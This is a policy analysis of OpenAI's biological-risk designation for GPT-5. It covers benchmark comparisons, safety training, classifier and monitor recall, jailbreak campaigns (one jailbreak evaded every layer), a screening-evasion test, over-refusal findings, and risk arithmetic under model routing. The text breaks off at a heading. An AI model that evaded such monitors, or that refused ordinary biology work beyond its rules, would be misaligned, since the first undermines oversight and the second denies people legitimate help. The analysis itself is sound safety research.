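According to SecureBio, the virology benchmark has 322 questions on practical laboratory knowledge. SecureBio's experts often answer only part of a benchmark, and for this one each expert received questions tailored to them, so the models may have had the harder task. The pathogen and molecular biology benchmarks are text only and cover the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens or with basic methods. World Class Biology requires written answers that only a few specialists could give. Wallace and colleagues describe a version with 70 questions, while the ChatGPT agent results used a set of ten.

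SecureBio concluded that gpt-5-thinking performed similarly to o3. The largest gap was 4.6 points in o3's favor, on the pathogen benchmark. gpt-5-thinking led by 3.5 points on World Class Biology, which is within the normal variation between runs. Both models scored well above human experts on every benchmark with an expert score.

The helpful-only versions often did worse than the ordinary ones. On the pathogen benchmark, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored almost 11 points lower than its ordinary version, and the helpful-only o3 about 12 points lower. Models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only a little, and the extra training may have reduced the models' knowledge or accuracy. The versions also had different dates, which may account for part of the gap. The ordinary version needs testing as well, because a helpful-only score is not always the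 highest a model can reach.

Helpful-only versions were essential in SecureBio's other tests, which gave a model tools and a longer piece of work. The ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in them. With refusals removed, the results were again close to those of o3:

- On a DNA design task, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 and o3 scored 1.000.
- When SecureBio added the requirement to evade screening, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.579 and o3 scored 0.493.
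- On automating a standard DNA assembly method on a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, o3 scored 0.22 and the human baseline was 0.22.
- On a long design exercise in virology, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830.

The clearest advantage for gpt-5-thinking was on the screening task, which is worrying because DNA order screening is meant to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. But this is one of several results, and SecureBio's manual testing also found the two helpful-only models broadly similar. In its summary of the tests with tools, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking substantially outperformed experienced humans, although it was slightly below them on the robot task.

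### Why o3 did not get the designation

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold in any tracked category, according to the *o3 and o4 mini system card*. In August, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI still described o3 as below High, even though OpenAI was by then treating ChatGPT agent as High. If test scores had decided the designation, gpt-5-thinking would have had the same status as o3.

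The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other. The SAG found o3 below the threshold, and OpenAI never claimed that gpt-5-thinking was above it. Both models could be slightly below High, with OpenAI treating the newer one as High as a precaution. Between April and August, OpenAI may have changed its policy on models just below the threshold.

The timing supports this explanation. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, as Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. By August it had also built reusable monitoring for ChatGPT agent, so designating gpt-5-thinking would have taken less work than designating o3 in April. These circumstances and OpenAI's stated wish to be ready for future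 updates could explain the decision without any jump in capability.

A more cautious policy seems a likelier reason for the designation than unpublished evidence. The SAG does not go by test scores alone, and it may have seen evidence that OpenAI did not publish. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom both evaluated gpt-5-thinking's biological and chemical capabilities before release, and the card contains no scores from either. But OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence, which would be strange if unpublished results had clearly separated gpt-5-thinking from o3.

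OpenAI evidently did not set a cutoff score for the High designation, so the lack of that designation for the fast model, gpt-5-main, does not imply that it scored below a cutoff.

### An open model tested in the same week

For the gpt-oss card, OpenAI used tests with the same five names and this time published a finding, which was that gpt-oss-120b was below High even after OpenAI had tried to make it as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web, and trained it further on biology, including practice at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

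The resulting model was still no better than o3 overall. It was one point ahead on tacit knowledge and behind on the other three tests that the researchers compared. For the card, OpenAI tested the final release rather than a slightly earlier version, and o3 was ahead on tacit knowledge too. Since such a small change in the model reversed a one-point lead, one-point differences between models on these tests deserve little weight.

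OpenAI said it placed gpt-oss below High because the model did not reach the indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging and cannot process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. An outside reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it only partly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting, but OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment, saying it provided a unique safety signal.

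However, gpt-5-thinking also fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI counted weakness at protocol debugging towards its finding that gpt-oss was below High, but treated gpt-5-thinking as High despite the same kind of weakness. The models are not equivalent, since gpt-5-thinking can handle images and had the best score on TroubleshootingBench. Even so, the comparison suggests that OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss had reached High, and whether gpt-5-thinking was close enough to justify precautions.

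OpenAI seems to have required more evidence before calling gpt-oss High, though one might expect it to be stricter with an open model, because it cannot withdraw downloadable weights or monitor how people use them. A precautionary designation would have been difficult to apply to gpt-oss, since most of the safeguards that come with the designation depend on OpenAI running the model itself.

### The missing results for gpt-5-main

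OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5 card focuses mainly on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and it gave figures for both on many standard safety tests. Its account of the biology tests does not mention gpt-5-main. SecureBio's table has no row for that model, and the two government institutes received early access to gpt-5-thinking. The appendix on standard safety tests includes gpt-5-main-mini but has no biology results.

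OpenAI may have tested gpt-5-main in biology and kept the results private, or it may have thought GPT-4o's successor didn't need the tests. The tests can be run on a fast model, since OpenAI reported results from four of the five for GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. Without results for gpt-5-main, outsiders can't tell whether leaving it out of the High designation was reasonable.

Readers can compare the two models only on tests of other abilities. gpt-5-main scored about 21 points lower than gpt-5-thinking on HealthBench Hard, which uses health conversations, and nine points lower on SimpleQA, which uses factual questions.

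This is weak evidence about biological weapons. Giving a patient good advice is quite different from finding the fault in a failed experiment, and SimpleQA tests recall of short facts that an attacker could look up. The gpt-5-main scores also don't come from a helpful-only version that OpenAI had tried to get the best possible biology performance from, so they are a poor measure of what an attacker could get from the model.

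HealthBench Hard is also a poor guide to the existing biology results. On that benchmark, o3 scored 31.6%, almost 15 points below gpt-5-thinking, yet the two models were level in biology. gpt-5-main scored only six points below o3, and its gap of about 21 points with gpt-5-thinking may not indicate much of a difference in biology either.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored one point apart, which is closer to the pattern in biology, but SimpleQA is also an imperfect guide to the biology results. In the gpt-oss card, gpt-oss-120b answered only 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, far fewer than gpt-5-main. Yet every model in OpenAI's comparison, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge and the average human on the virology test. A model can therefore pass these two baselines even if it is much worse than the best models at recalling facts. gpt-5-main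 would not necessarily have passed them, since some of the models had web access and gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model.

A better argument for leaving gpt-5-main out is that if gpt-5-thinking was only on the cusp of High, any model clearly weaker in biology would fall below that threshold. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on gpt-5-main being clearly weaker in biology, and OpenAI published nothing about that.

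How likely that is depends partly on whether dangerous help comes mainly from knowledge or from reasoning. Wallace and colleagues wrote that many harmful capabilities come from "synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". If so, a fast model that knows nearly as much as the reasoning model could give similar help. But the models were weakest at diagnosing laboratory errors, where reasoning through several possible causes should help. The most informative missing figures would therefore be gpt-5-main's scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, for both its ordinary and helpful-only versions.

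## Which safeguards covered which models

After deciding to treat gpt-5-thinking as High, OpenAI protected it with specialised safety training, automated monitoring, account bans and extra conditions for developers. OpenAI described the same safeguards for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not for gpt-5-thinking-nano or the fast models.

OpenAI had built most of this system for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier. It was concerned that a novice might use a model to obtain or make a known biological threat, the danger behind the High threshold, and that an expert might use one to do so more easily. OpenAI expected anyone attempting this to need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so it wanted several layers of safeguards that could each stop a dangerous answer, and a way to identify and ban people who kept trying.

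### Safety training

The safeguards rest on a taxonomy of biological content. OpenAI used it to train the models, to build the monitoring and to find accounts for human review. Its most important categories are:

- **Biological weaponization:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as making an attack more effective.
- **High-risk dual-use biology:** practical help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a biological agent that can replicate itself. This includes work on vaccines and medicines.
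- **Low-risk dual-use biology:** general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) had explained this approach. The company considered step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting risky in the wrong hands, so it would give the general public high-level information that an expert could use but a novice could not act on.

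OpenAI tested the training on two sets of prompts. Biology PhDs wrote one set while trying to get a model to give forbidden answers. The other set resembled real use, but OpenAI had filtered it to contain mostly dual-use and weaponization requests. Each score is the share of answers that were not unsafe.

| Prompts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from biology PhDs | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
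| Filtered prompts resembling real use | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On the experts' prompts, o3 gave an unsafe answer about 17% of the time and gpt-5-thinking about 8%. These rates measure how often training alone failed in hard cases and the other layers of safeguards would have been needed. They are not failure rates for ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty.

OpenAI gave no score for gpt-5-main, although it ran these tests on models it had not designated High, including o3 and o4-mini. The *ChatGPT agent* system card gives o4-mini's scores on the same two sets (0.779 and 0.905) and notes that o4-mini was not a High model in biology. A score for gpt-5-main would have shown how well its training worked on biology prompts, whatever its designation.

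### The topical classifier and the reasoning monitor

Because training sometimes fails, OpenAI also ran two automated checks outside the model. First, a fast model called the topical classifier determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower model called the reasoning monitor determines which category of the taxonomy the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the model's calls to external tools, and the final answer.

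OpenAI wrote that these system-level protections cover "100%" of traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including its pro version, and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It described the coverage by model, so the checks that applied might have changed when a conversation switched models.

OpenAI measured each check's recall, the share of relevant content it caught, and its precision, the share of flagged content that was relevant. The topical classifier missed 4% of biology content (recall 0.960), and about a quarter of what it flagged was not about biology (precision 0.737). The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the weaponization and practical dual-use content in its test (recall 0.838), and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable (precision 0.647).

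These figures date from the launch of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reused the classifier and monitor for GPT-5 without testing them again. They may have performed somewhat differently on GPT-5's answers, particularly if its new training produced more partial answers close to the line between high-risk and low-risk biology.

OpenAI tested the classifier on prompts and answers that represented real traffic, with synthetic labels marking them as biology or not. It then set the classifier's cutoff so that recall would be at least 0.95. It tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases. Biology experts labeled these examples by hand.

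If the two checks' rates could simply be multiplied, the checks together would catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80). On the same assumption, if gpt-5-thinking answered only 8% of the hardest prompts unsafely, fewer than 2% of those prompts would get a dangerous answer through every layer.

This calculation is not valid, and the true figure could be well above or below 2%. The classifier's recall is an average over all biology content, and dangerous content may be easier or harder than average to recognise as biology. The monitor's recall was measured on unusually hard examples, so it is probably higher on more typical dangerous content. Multiplying the two assumes that the layers fail independently, but a prompt that misleads the model may also produce an answer that is hard for the monitor to classify. The system checks a conversation at several points, so it has more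 than one chance to catch a problem.

Even so, the monitor's recall looks low compared with what OpenAI said it needed. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios in June that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient to prevent harmful use. He wanted near perfection, with human reviewers quickly finding whatever the automated systems missed. A monitor that misses 16% of a hard test set doesn't meet that standard alone, so much depends on the review of accounts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment *Risky Business* praised the safeguards on ChatGPT agent but cautioned that the real test would be how they performed.

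### Account enforcement and API measures

OpenAI scanned conversations with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini for signs that someone was trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on such threats, could ban the user, and OpenAI might notify the police in extreme cases. It also tried to stop banned users from returning under other accounts.

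This layer can act after a dangerous answer has already reached someone. OpenAI argued that a person would still need weeks or months to cause harm, which would leave time to intervene. Before launching ChatGPT agent, it ran two days of its expert testers' conversations through the enforcement process. Every tester active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. The result is encouraging, but the testers were deliberately asking for dangerous material, and a more cautious user might be harder to notice.

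The API needed additional measures because OpenAI often can't tell whether a harmful request comes from a developer or from one of the developer's customers, who may number in the thousands. OpenAI introduced a field called safety_identifier, in which a developer can send a stable code for each customer. If OpenAI detects misuse by a customer, it can hold back answers to that customer until the monitor has checked them, interrupt an answer while the model is writing it, or reject the customer's future requests.

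The field was optional. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the field with gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and might withdraw access if the developer declined. It could also require payment or identity information before allowing access to those two models. OpenAI has agreed not to retain model output for some API customers, but it still screened that output for dangerous biology and chemistry.

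According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Identifiers for individual customers let OpenAI block one customer without blocking the whole organisation.

The guide refers to "requests to GPT-5" without listing versions. In the API, that name meant only the reasoning model, so a developer using the fast model could not tell from the guide whether OpenAI classified requests to that model in the same way. The penalties could apply to more models than the monitoring, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that it might suspend a developer's access to "the GPT-5 models" in general.

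### Coverage by model

The table shows which models OpenAI named for each safeguard. The usage policies in the last row are general rules that forbid using any OpenAI product to cause harm.

| Safeguard | gpt-5-thinking and pro | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking-nano | gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the biology taxonomy | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
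| Topical classifier | Yes, all traffic | Yes, all traffic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reasoning monitor | Yes, for content classed as biology | Yes, for content classed as biology | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scanning for accounts to ban | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Biology conditions in the API | Yes (pro not in the API at launch) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safe-completions training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
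| General usage policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A safeguard marked "not stated" may still have been in place. In its June post, OpenAI wrote that it had put biology monitors "across all product surfaces with frontier models". It had also introduced early versions of all the protections on "many current models, like o3", which it considered below High. OpenAI did not wait for a High designation before adding safeguards, and it may have monitored gpt-5-main too.

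The June statement doesn't make clear whether the monitors covered gpt-5-main. ChatGPT offers frontier models, so the monitors might have covered everything in it. OpenAI might also have meant only the frontier models' own traffic, and it never said whether gpt-5-main counted as one. The wording in the August card favours the narrower reading. If the monitors had covered all of ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since that is a stronger claim than covering 100% of the traffic of certain models.

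OpenAI's 2026 help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API apply extra automated safeguards to "some requests" about biology and cybersecurity, but it does not specify which models are involved. The page is evidence of OpenAI's practice in 2026 and cannot establish which safeguards covered gpt-5-main at its launch.

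Developers could similarly use the API to choose nano, a reasoning model for which OpenAI had published no biology safeguards.

### What protected gpt-5-main

The main protection OpenAI described for gpt-5-main was safe-completions, the training method it used for the whole GPT-5 family. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, training penalizes responses that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. It rewards safe responses for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by declining and offering a useful alternative.

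OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request for the exact electrical specifications needed to set off fireworks. The older o3 treated the request as probably well-intentioned and answered it in full. GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered a checklist of questions for a supplier.

Since the method enforces OpenAI's safety policy, gpt-5-main had presumably learned to decline requests for help with biological weapons, but there is no measure of how reliably it did so. OpenAI's main published comparison of safety and helpfulness covered GPT-5 Thinking and o3 but not the fast model. On other subjects, the card reports that gpt-5-main did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at avoiding unsafe answers about violent and non-violent wrongdoing in a set of realistic conversations. OpenAI credited safe-completions with the improvement.

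The results were less reassuring when the prompts were adversarial. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to prompts that its models should not answer, and measured how often the models still avoided an unsafe answer. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main scored 0.934 and gpt-5-thinking 0.995, meaning they gave unsafe answers 6.6% and 0.5% of the time, respectively. gpt-5-main also scored lower on prompts about violence, on sexual content, and on abuse, disinformation and hate.

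GPT-4o, the earlier fast model, was also easier to jailbreak than o3, the earlier reasoning model. On the crime prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.937 and o3 scored 0.985. OpenAI wrote that reasoning helps its models follow specific safety guidelines and resist attempts to bypass them, which may explain the difference.

None of the test's four groups of prompts concerned biological weapons, and a model can be weak against jailbreaks about fraud, say, but strong on a subject to which its developers gave special attention. An unsafe answer also may not be useful, especially if the model lacks the knowledge to help. The test shows only that gpt-5-main's general safety training was easier to defeat than gpt-5-thinking's. That makes outside monitoring more valuable for gpt-5-main, if it has enough biological knowledge to be dangerous.

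### The cost of covering more traffic

OpenAI could have announced the full set of biology safeguards for every GPT-5 model, but wider coverage would have blocked more harmless questions. It set up the classifier and the monitor to catch as much dangerous content as possible, and accepted that they would "sometimes accidentally prevent safe uses of the product". It also acknowledged that its conservative biology policy was more likely to refuse harmless questions than to let dangerous ones through. Experts testing ChatGPT agent reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in a safe conversation about biology.

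A false positive affects the user differently at each of the two checks. If the topical classifier wrongly flags a conversation about cooking as biology, the reasoning monitor then reviews it, and the user may notice nothing. But the user may never see an answer about vaccines that the monitor wrongly flags.

In OpenAI's test, 35% of the monitor's flags were wrong. The share could be higher in ordinary use, because real attempts to build a weapon are presumably very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million biology conversations included 100 dangerous ones and that the monitor wrongly blocked 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless conversations and at most 100 dangerous ones. The fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT, so extending the monitor to it could have affected many students, patients and teachers.

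Refusals would affect researchers most. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop all the work that follows in an automated research process. Some refusals were justified, since a third of the prompts involved dual-use targets such as toxins, but the wide range suggests that developers disagree about what a scientist should be able to ask. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents on biology tasks, found significant refusal rates even on routine work and partly attributed them to safeguards that react more to a request's wording than to its biology.

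People whose legitimate requests are blocked have limited options. On its help page, OpenAI suggests that they narrow the request and leave out unnecessary procedural details, though a laboratory scientist may need those details. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier in the API. It planned a special access programme to give vetted researchers less restricted versions of gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse to help with weaponization.

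The reasoning monitor also takes time and computing power, and users may have to wait for it before they see an answer. The delay is a bigger drawback for a model whose main advantage is speed. OpenAI did not cite any of these drawbacks as its reason for naming only two models, but they would be sensible grounds for leaving out a model it believed to be well below the threshold.

These grounds would be weaker if gpt-5-main was close to the threshold. OpenAI accepted the same false alarms for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which it had not separately designated. It could also reduce false alarms by narrowing what the monitor blocks, while still monitoring every model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 542 test prompts from SecureBio, argues for this kind of precision. It proposes that models refuse the most dangerous requests from almost everyone, reserve detailed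 dual-use help for verified scientists, and always answer questions about ordinary biology, including general questions about risky subjects.

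## Does a per-model designation hold up when a router chooses the model?

OpenAI attached its biology safeguards to named models, while ChatGPT's router decided which model most users got. This could work only if gpt-5-main, the fast model without a designation, was safe enough by itself. OpenAI did not publish the results that would show whether it was.

### The case for designating single models

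In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI did not argue for designating one model rather than the whole product. The way it described its safeguards suggests an argument in three steps:

1. The risk comes from the model that writes the answer.
2. The safeguards apply to everything that a High model handles, however the request reached it.
3. The router therefore cannot send a request to a High model without the safeguards applying.

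The claim about where risk comes from is plausible, because any dangerous help ChatGPT gives a novice is in text that a model wrote. The router only picks the model, and picking gpt-5-main does not give that model abilities it lacked. A designation for gpt-5-thinking also means the same thing in the API, which has no router, as it does in ChatGPT. A designation for "ChatGPT with its router" would leave open what OpenAI should do about developers who use the API.

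The claim about safeguards rests on OpenAI's statement that its automated checks cover all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI also reported "system reliability" above 99.9% for both the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor. OpenAI did not define this term in the card, but presumably it means the checks nearly always ran when they should have. If so, outages were a much smaller problem than the dangerous answers the monitor missed while running.

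Outside testing gives some idea of how well this protection worked. People using a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons content out of gpt-5-thinking. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. In a separate ten-day exercise, 19 testers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours testing through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon and that the monitor would have blocked all three.

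The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the monitor's design, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching it when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

If the safeguards do follow the model, router errors cannot remove them. A simple question sent to gpt-5-thinking by mistake gets a slower answer and full monitoring, while a hard one sent to gpt-5-main gets a weaker answer.

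However, the argument shows only that the High model's answers have protection. To conclude that ChatGPT as a whole is acceptably safe, one must also assume that every model without a designation is safe enough with whatever protection it has.

### The arithmetic of routing

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. It is an illustration and does not come from OpenAI.

Suppose that a product contains n models and that model i answers a share p_i of the dangerous requests. Let r_i be the residual risk of a request that model i answers, meaning the risk that remains after the model's safeguards have done their work. If the requests are independent of each other, the average risk is:

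R = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_n r_n

The shares add up to 1, so R is a weighted average and can't exceed the largest r_i. If OpenAI decides that a risk of T is acceptable and every model is at or below T, then the product is also at or below T, whatever shares the router produces.

Per-model designation is therefore sound if OpenAI's safeguards bring the designated models down to T and every undesignated model is already at or below T. If an undesignated model is above T, the average risk may still look acceptable because the router sends that model few dangerous requests. But that average understates the risk when users can select the model directly.

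The risk r_i also depends on which requests a model receives. A router that sends harder questions to gpt-5-thinking changes the mix of requests for both models. For the limit to hold under every possible router, r_i must be the risk from the most dangerous kind of request model i might get, which may be well above its risk on a typical dangerous request.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's risk is its capability multiplied by its leak rate. Capability means how much an unsafe answer would help an attacker, on a scale where the strongest model scores 1.0. The leak rate is the share of dangerous requests that get an unsafe answer despite all the model's safeguards. All the numbers in the table are invented.

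| | Monitored reasoning model | Unmonitored fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Leak rate | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Risk if help counts in proportion to capability | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| Risk if help at 0.5 is useless | 0.02 | 0 |
| Risk if help at 0.5 is already enough | 0.02 | 0.07 |

If help is weighted by the model's capability, the fast model is 1.75 times as risky as the reasoning model, because it is half as capable but leaks 3.5 times as often. At these leak rates, the fast model would be safer only if its capability were below about 0.29 times the reasoning model's (0.02 ÷ 0.07).

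The result can reverse if help below a certain level gives an attacker no real advantage. If that level is 0.8, the fast model's unsafe answers do no harm however many get out, and OpenAI would be right to concentrate its safeguards on the reasoning model. But if the level is 0.4, both models are above it, so an unsafe answer from either is enough to help an attacker, and the fast model is 3.5 times as risky as the reasoning model.

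These numbers are not estimates of GPT-5, since OpenAI published neither a biology leak rate nor a biology capability score for gpt-5-main.

OpenAI expects attackers to try repeatedly, which would widen the difference between the two models. With a leak rate of 0.07, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. With a leak rate of 0.02, the chance is 64%, or 18% if OpenAI bans the account after ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures, but the example shows why account bans matter as much as the monitor does.

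### Whether uplift is graded or has a threshold

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". The choice between the table's rows depends on whether uplift is graded, so that any help adds some danger, or has a threshold, below which a novice still fails.

The best reason to expect something like a threshold is that making a biological weapon takes a series of steps, and failure at any of them can end the project. OpenAI's test questions divide the work into five stages. If a novice using a model has a 90% chance of getting through each stage, independently of the others, the chance of completing all five is 59%. If the chance at each stage is 50%, the overall chance falls to 3%. Gradual differences between models can therefore produce something close to a threshold in the outcome.

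That comparison leaves out the safeguards. If an attacker also needed a new leak at every stage and had only one try at each, the fast model in the example would again be riskier, by a factor of 16 (1.75⁵). An attacker who could retry without limit would do better with the stronger model. The number of tries depends largely on account enforcement, so the safeguards partly determine which model is more dangerous.

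The best reason to expect graded uplift is that attackers need different amounts of help. Some novices need much less than others, and experts might need help with only one step. Even if each person has a sharp threshold for success, those thresholds differ, so a slightly better model lets a few more people succeed. Attackers can also combine a model's partial help with what they get from textbooks, colleagues and other models.

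OpenAI set the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework to decide when to act. Danger may not begin exactly at that point, so the threshold does not resolve this question.

It seems likely that a model must pass some threshold of biology capability to add much risk to an individual project, but that risk rises more smoothly with capability across everyone who might attempt one. If so, a model far below gpt-5-thinking in biology would add little risk, while one slightly below it could add a good deal if its safeguards were weaker. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these gpt-5-main is.

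### Users meet one product

Critics of the router mostly argued about whether it served users well, and few asked what a risk designation should apply to. The closest academic discussion is in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review by Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) of how OpenAI's models developed. They argue that routing, tool access, safety tuning and interface design are now part of the effective system, so "the model" and "the deployed system" are hard to separate. In their view, OpenAI deliberately left the definition of a model unclear in how it presented GPT-5.

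Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model. Someone who heard that OpenAI treated "GPT-5" as High could easily have assumed that the same protections covered every answer in ChatGPT.

That is a good argument for clearer communication but a weaker one for no longer designating each model separately, because users' beliefs about the product do not affect what a model can do or which checks OpenAI runs on it.

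A stronger version of the objection is that the models together may be able to do things that no single model can. Goldman quotes William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, who doubted that human-level AI would "literally be one set of weights" and thought a collection of models would do just as well. A collection might also be able to help a novice through a long project when no single model could, though Falcon was not discussing weapons.

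Testing the whole system would catch such effects, but it could miss a weak component. A tester who sends dangerous requests through the router measures the average, R. If the router sends nearly all of them to the monitored model, the test will mostly measure that model, and the product will look safe even if the fast model is not. The components therefore also need to be tested separately. OpenAI did some whole-system testing, including a set of campaigns inside ChatGPT, but it described the aim as assessing gpt-5-thinking.

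Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, raised a different possibility in Goldman's article. He believes the router sometimes sends parts of one query to different models and joins the results, which would explain subtle contradictions in some answers, but he said he could not confirm this. If he is right, no single model writes such an answer, and the argument for per-model designation starts from a false assumption. OpenAI has described the router as choosing a model for each message, which is evidence against his view.

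### Context that passes between models

The formula for R treats each request as separate. In a conversation, the model that writes the next answer normally reads the earlier messages, including answers that a different model wrote. Its risk then depends on those messages, so r_i is no longer a fixed property of model i.

Suppose a dangerous procedure has two halves, each harmless alone, and a user gets one half from gpt-5-main and the other from gpt-5-thinking. Each answer alone has zero risk, so every r_i is zero and the formula gives zero for any mix of models. But the user now has the whole procedure, so the risk of the conversation is higher than the largest r_i, which the formula does not allow.

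Context can also make a weak model more useful. If gpt-5-thinking has already worked out a plan, gpt-5-main can explain or reorganise it even if it could not have produced the plan itself. A capability test that gives gpt-5-main each question in a fresh conversation would not measure this effect.

A defender of per-model designation can reply that the router did not create the problem, because a user could get both halves from one model, or one of them from a library. OpenAI considered this danger in the card as incremental leaking, which covers users who ask for steadily more detail or combine harmless information from several sessions. It judged the risk low because novices in a test of its safeguards "were unable to gain significant uplift". But OpenAI did not say in the card which models those novices used, or whether their conversations moved between models.

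The router adds a difficulty because it can split a conversation between two models. If the automated checks cover only one model's turns, they may never examine both parts together. OpenAI could solve this by having the checks cover the whole conversation, whichever model wrote each part. It may already do so, but its description of the checks is unclear on this point.

### The router's record

Another objection is that the router keeps changing, as it did in its first months, so an assessment made at launch may soon be out of date.

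On 8 August 2025, the day after launch, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for a chunk of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the post on his blog, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) also reported the fault. Altman did not give details, but the most likely explanation is that the fast model answered questions meant for the reasoning model. He also announced changes to the router's decision boundary, which determines which model gets a question, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. According to Goldman, OpenAI later said that it had fixed the fault.

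Two days after that post, Altman said the share of people using reasoning models on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The launch had therefore brought reasoning models to many people who had rarely or never selected one. Still, most users in both groups did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

These are shares of users, and they cannot be converted into shares of messages because someone who sent 40 messages and got one answer from the reasoning model counts the same as someone who used it all day. OpenAI has not published the share of messages, or of biology questions, that the router sent to each model, so outsiders cannot fill in p_i.

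In September 2025 OpenAI began testing an additional routing rule for sensitive and emotional conversations. In December it made a bigger change, ending automatic switching to reasoning models for free and Go users. This rollback affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cited WIRED. These users' new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, had no High designation in biology, since OpenAI did not treat any Instant model as High until May 2026.

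Cost may influence such changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI releases, argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that OpenAI has an incentive to send requests to models that use less computing power. Some users suspected the same, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*. The share of requests that reaches each model may therefore depend on OpenAI's budget as well as on the questions people ask.

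The limit on R answers this objection as long as each model is safe enough alone. The limit holds for any set of shares, so the launch-day fault, the new decision boundary and the December rollback could not have pushed the average risk above that of the riskiest model. A designation for the whole routed system would be less stable, since every significant change to the router might require a new assessment.

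If the fast model is not safe enough alone, the changes do matter. Suppose, using the invented numbers from the worked example, that the router had sent 20% of dangerous requests to the reasoning model and OpenAI then switched the router off. If uplift is graded, the average risk rises from 0.032 to 0.035. If the fast model's help is useless, the average falls from 0.004 to zero, because the router no longer sends anyone to the reasoning model. The December rollback may have made ChatGPT slightly safer or slightly more dangerous, and OpenAI has not published enough about its Instant models of that period to tell which.

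### The fast model's unpublished capability

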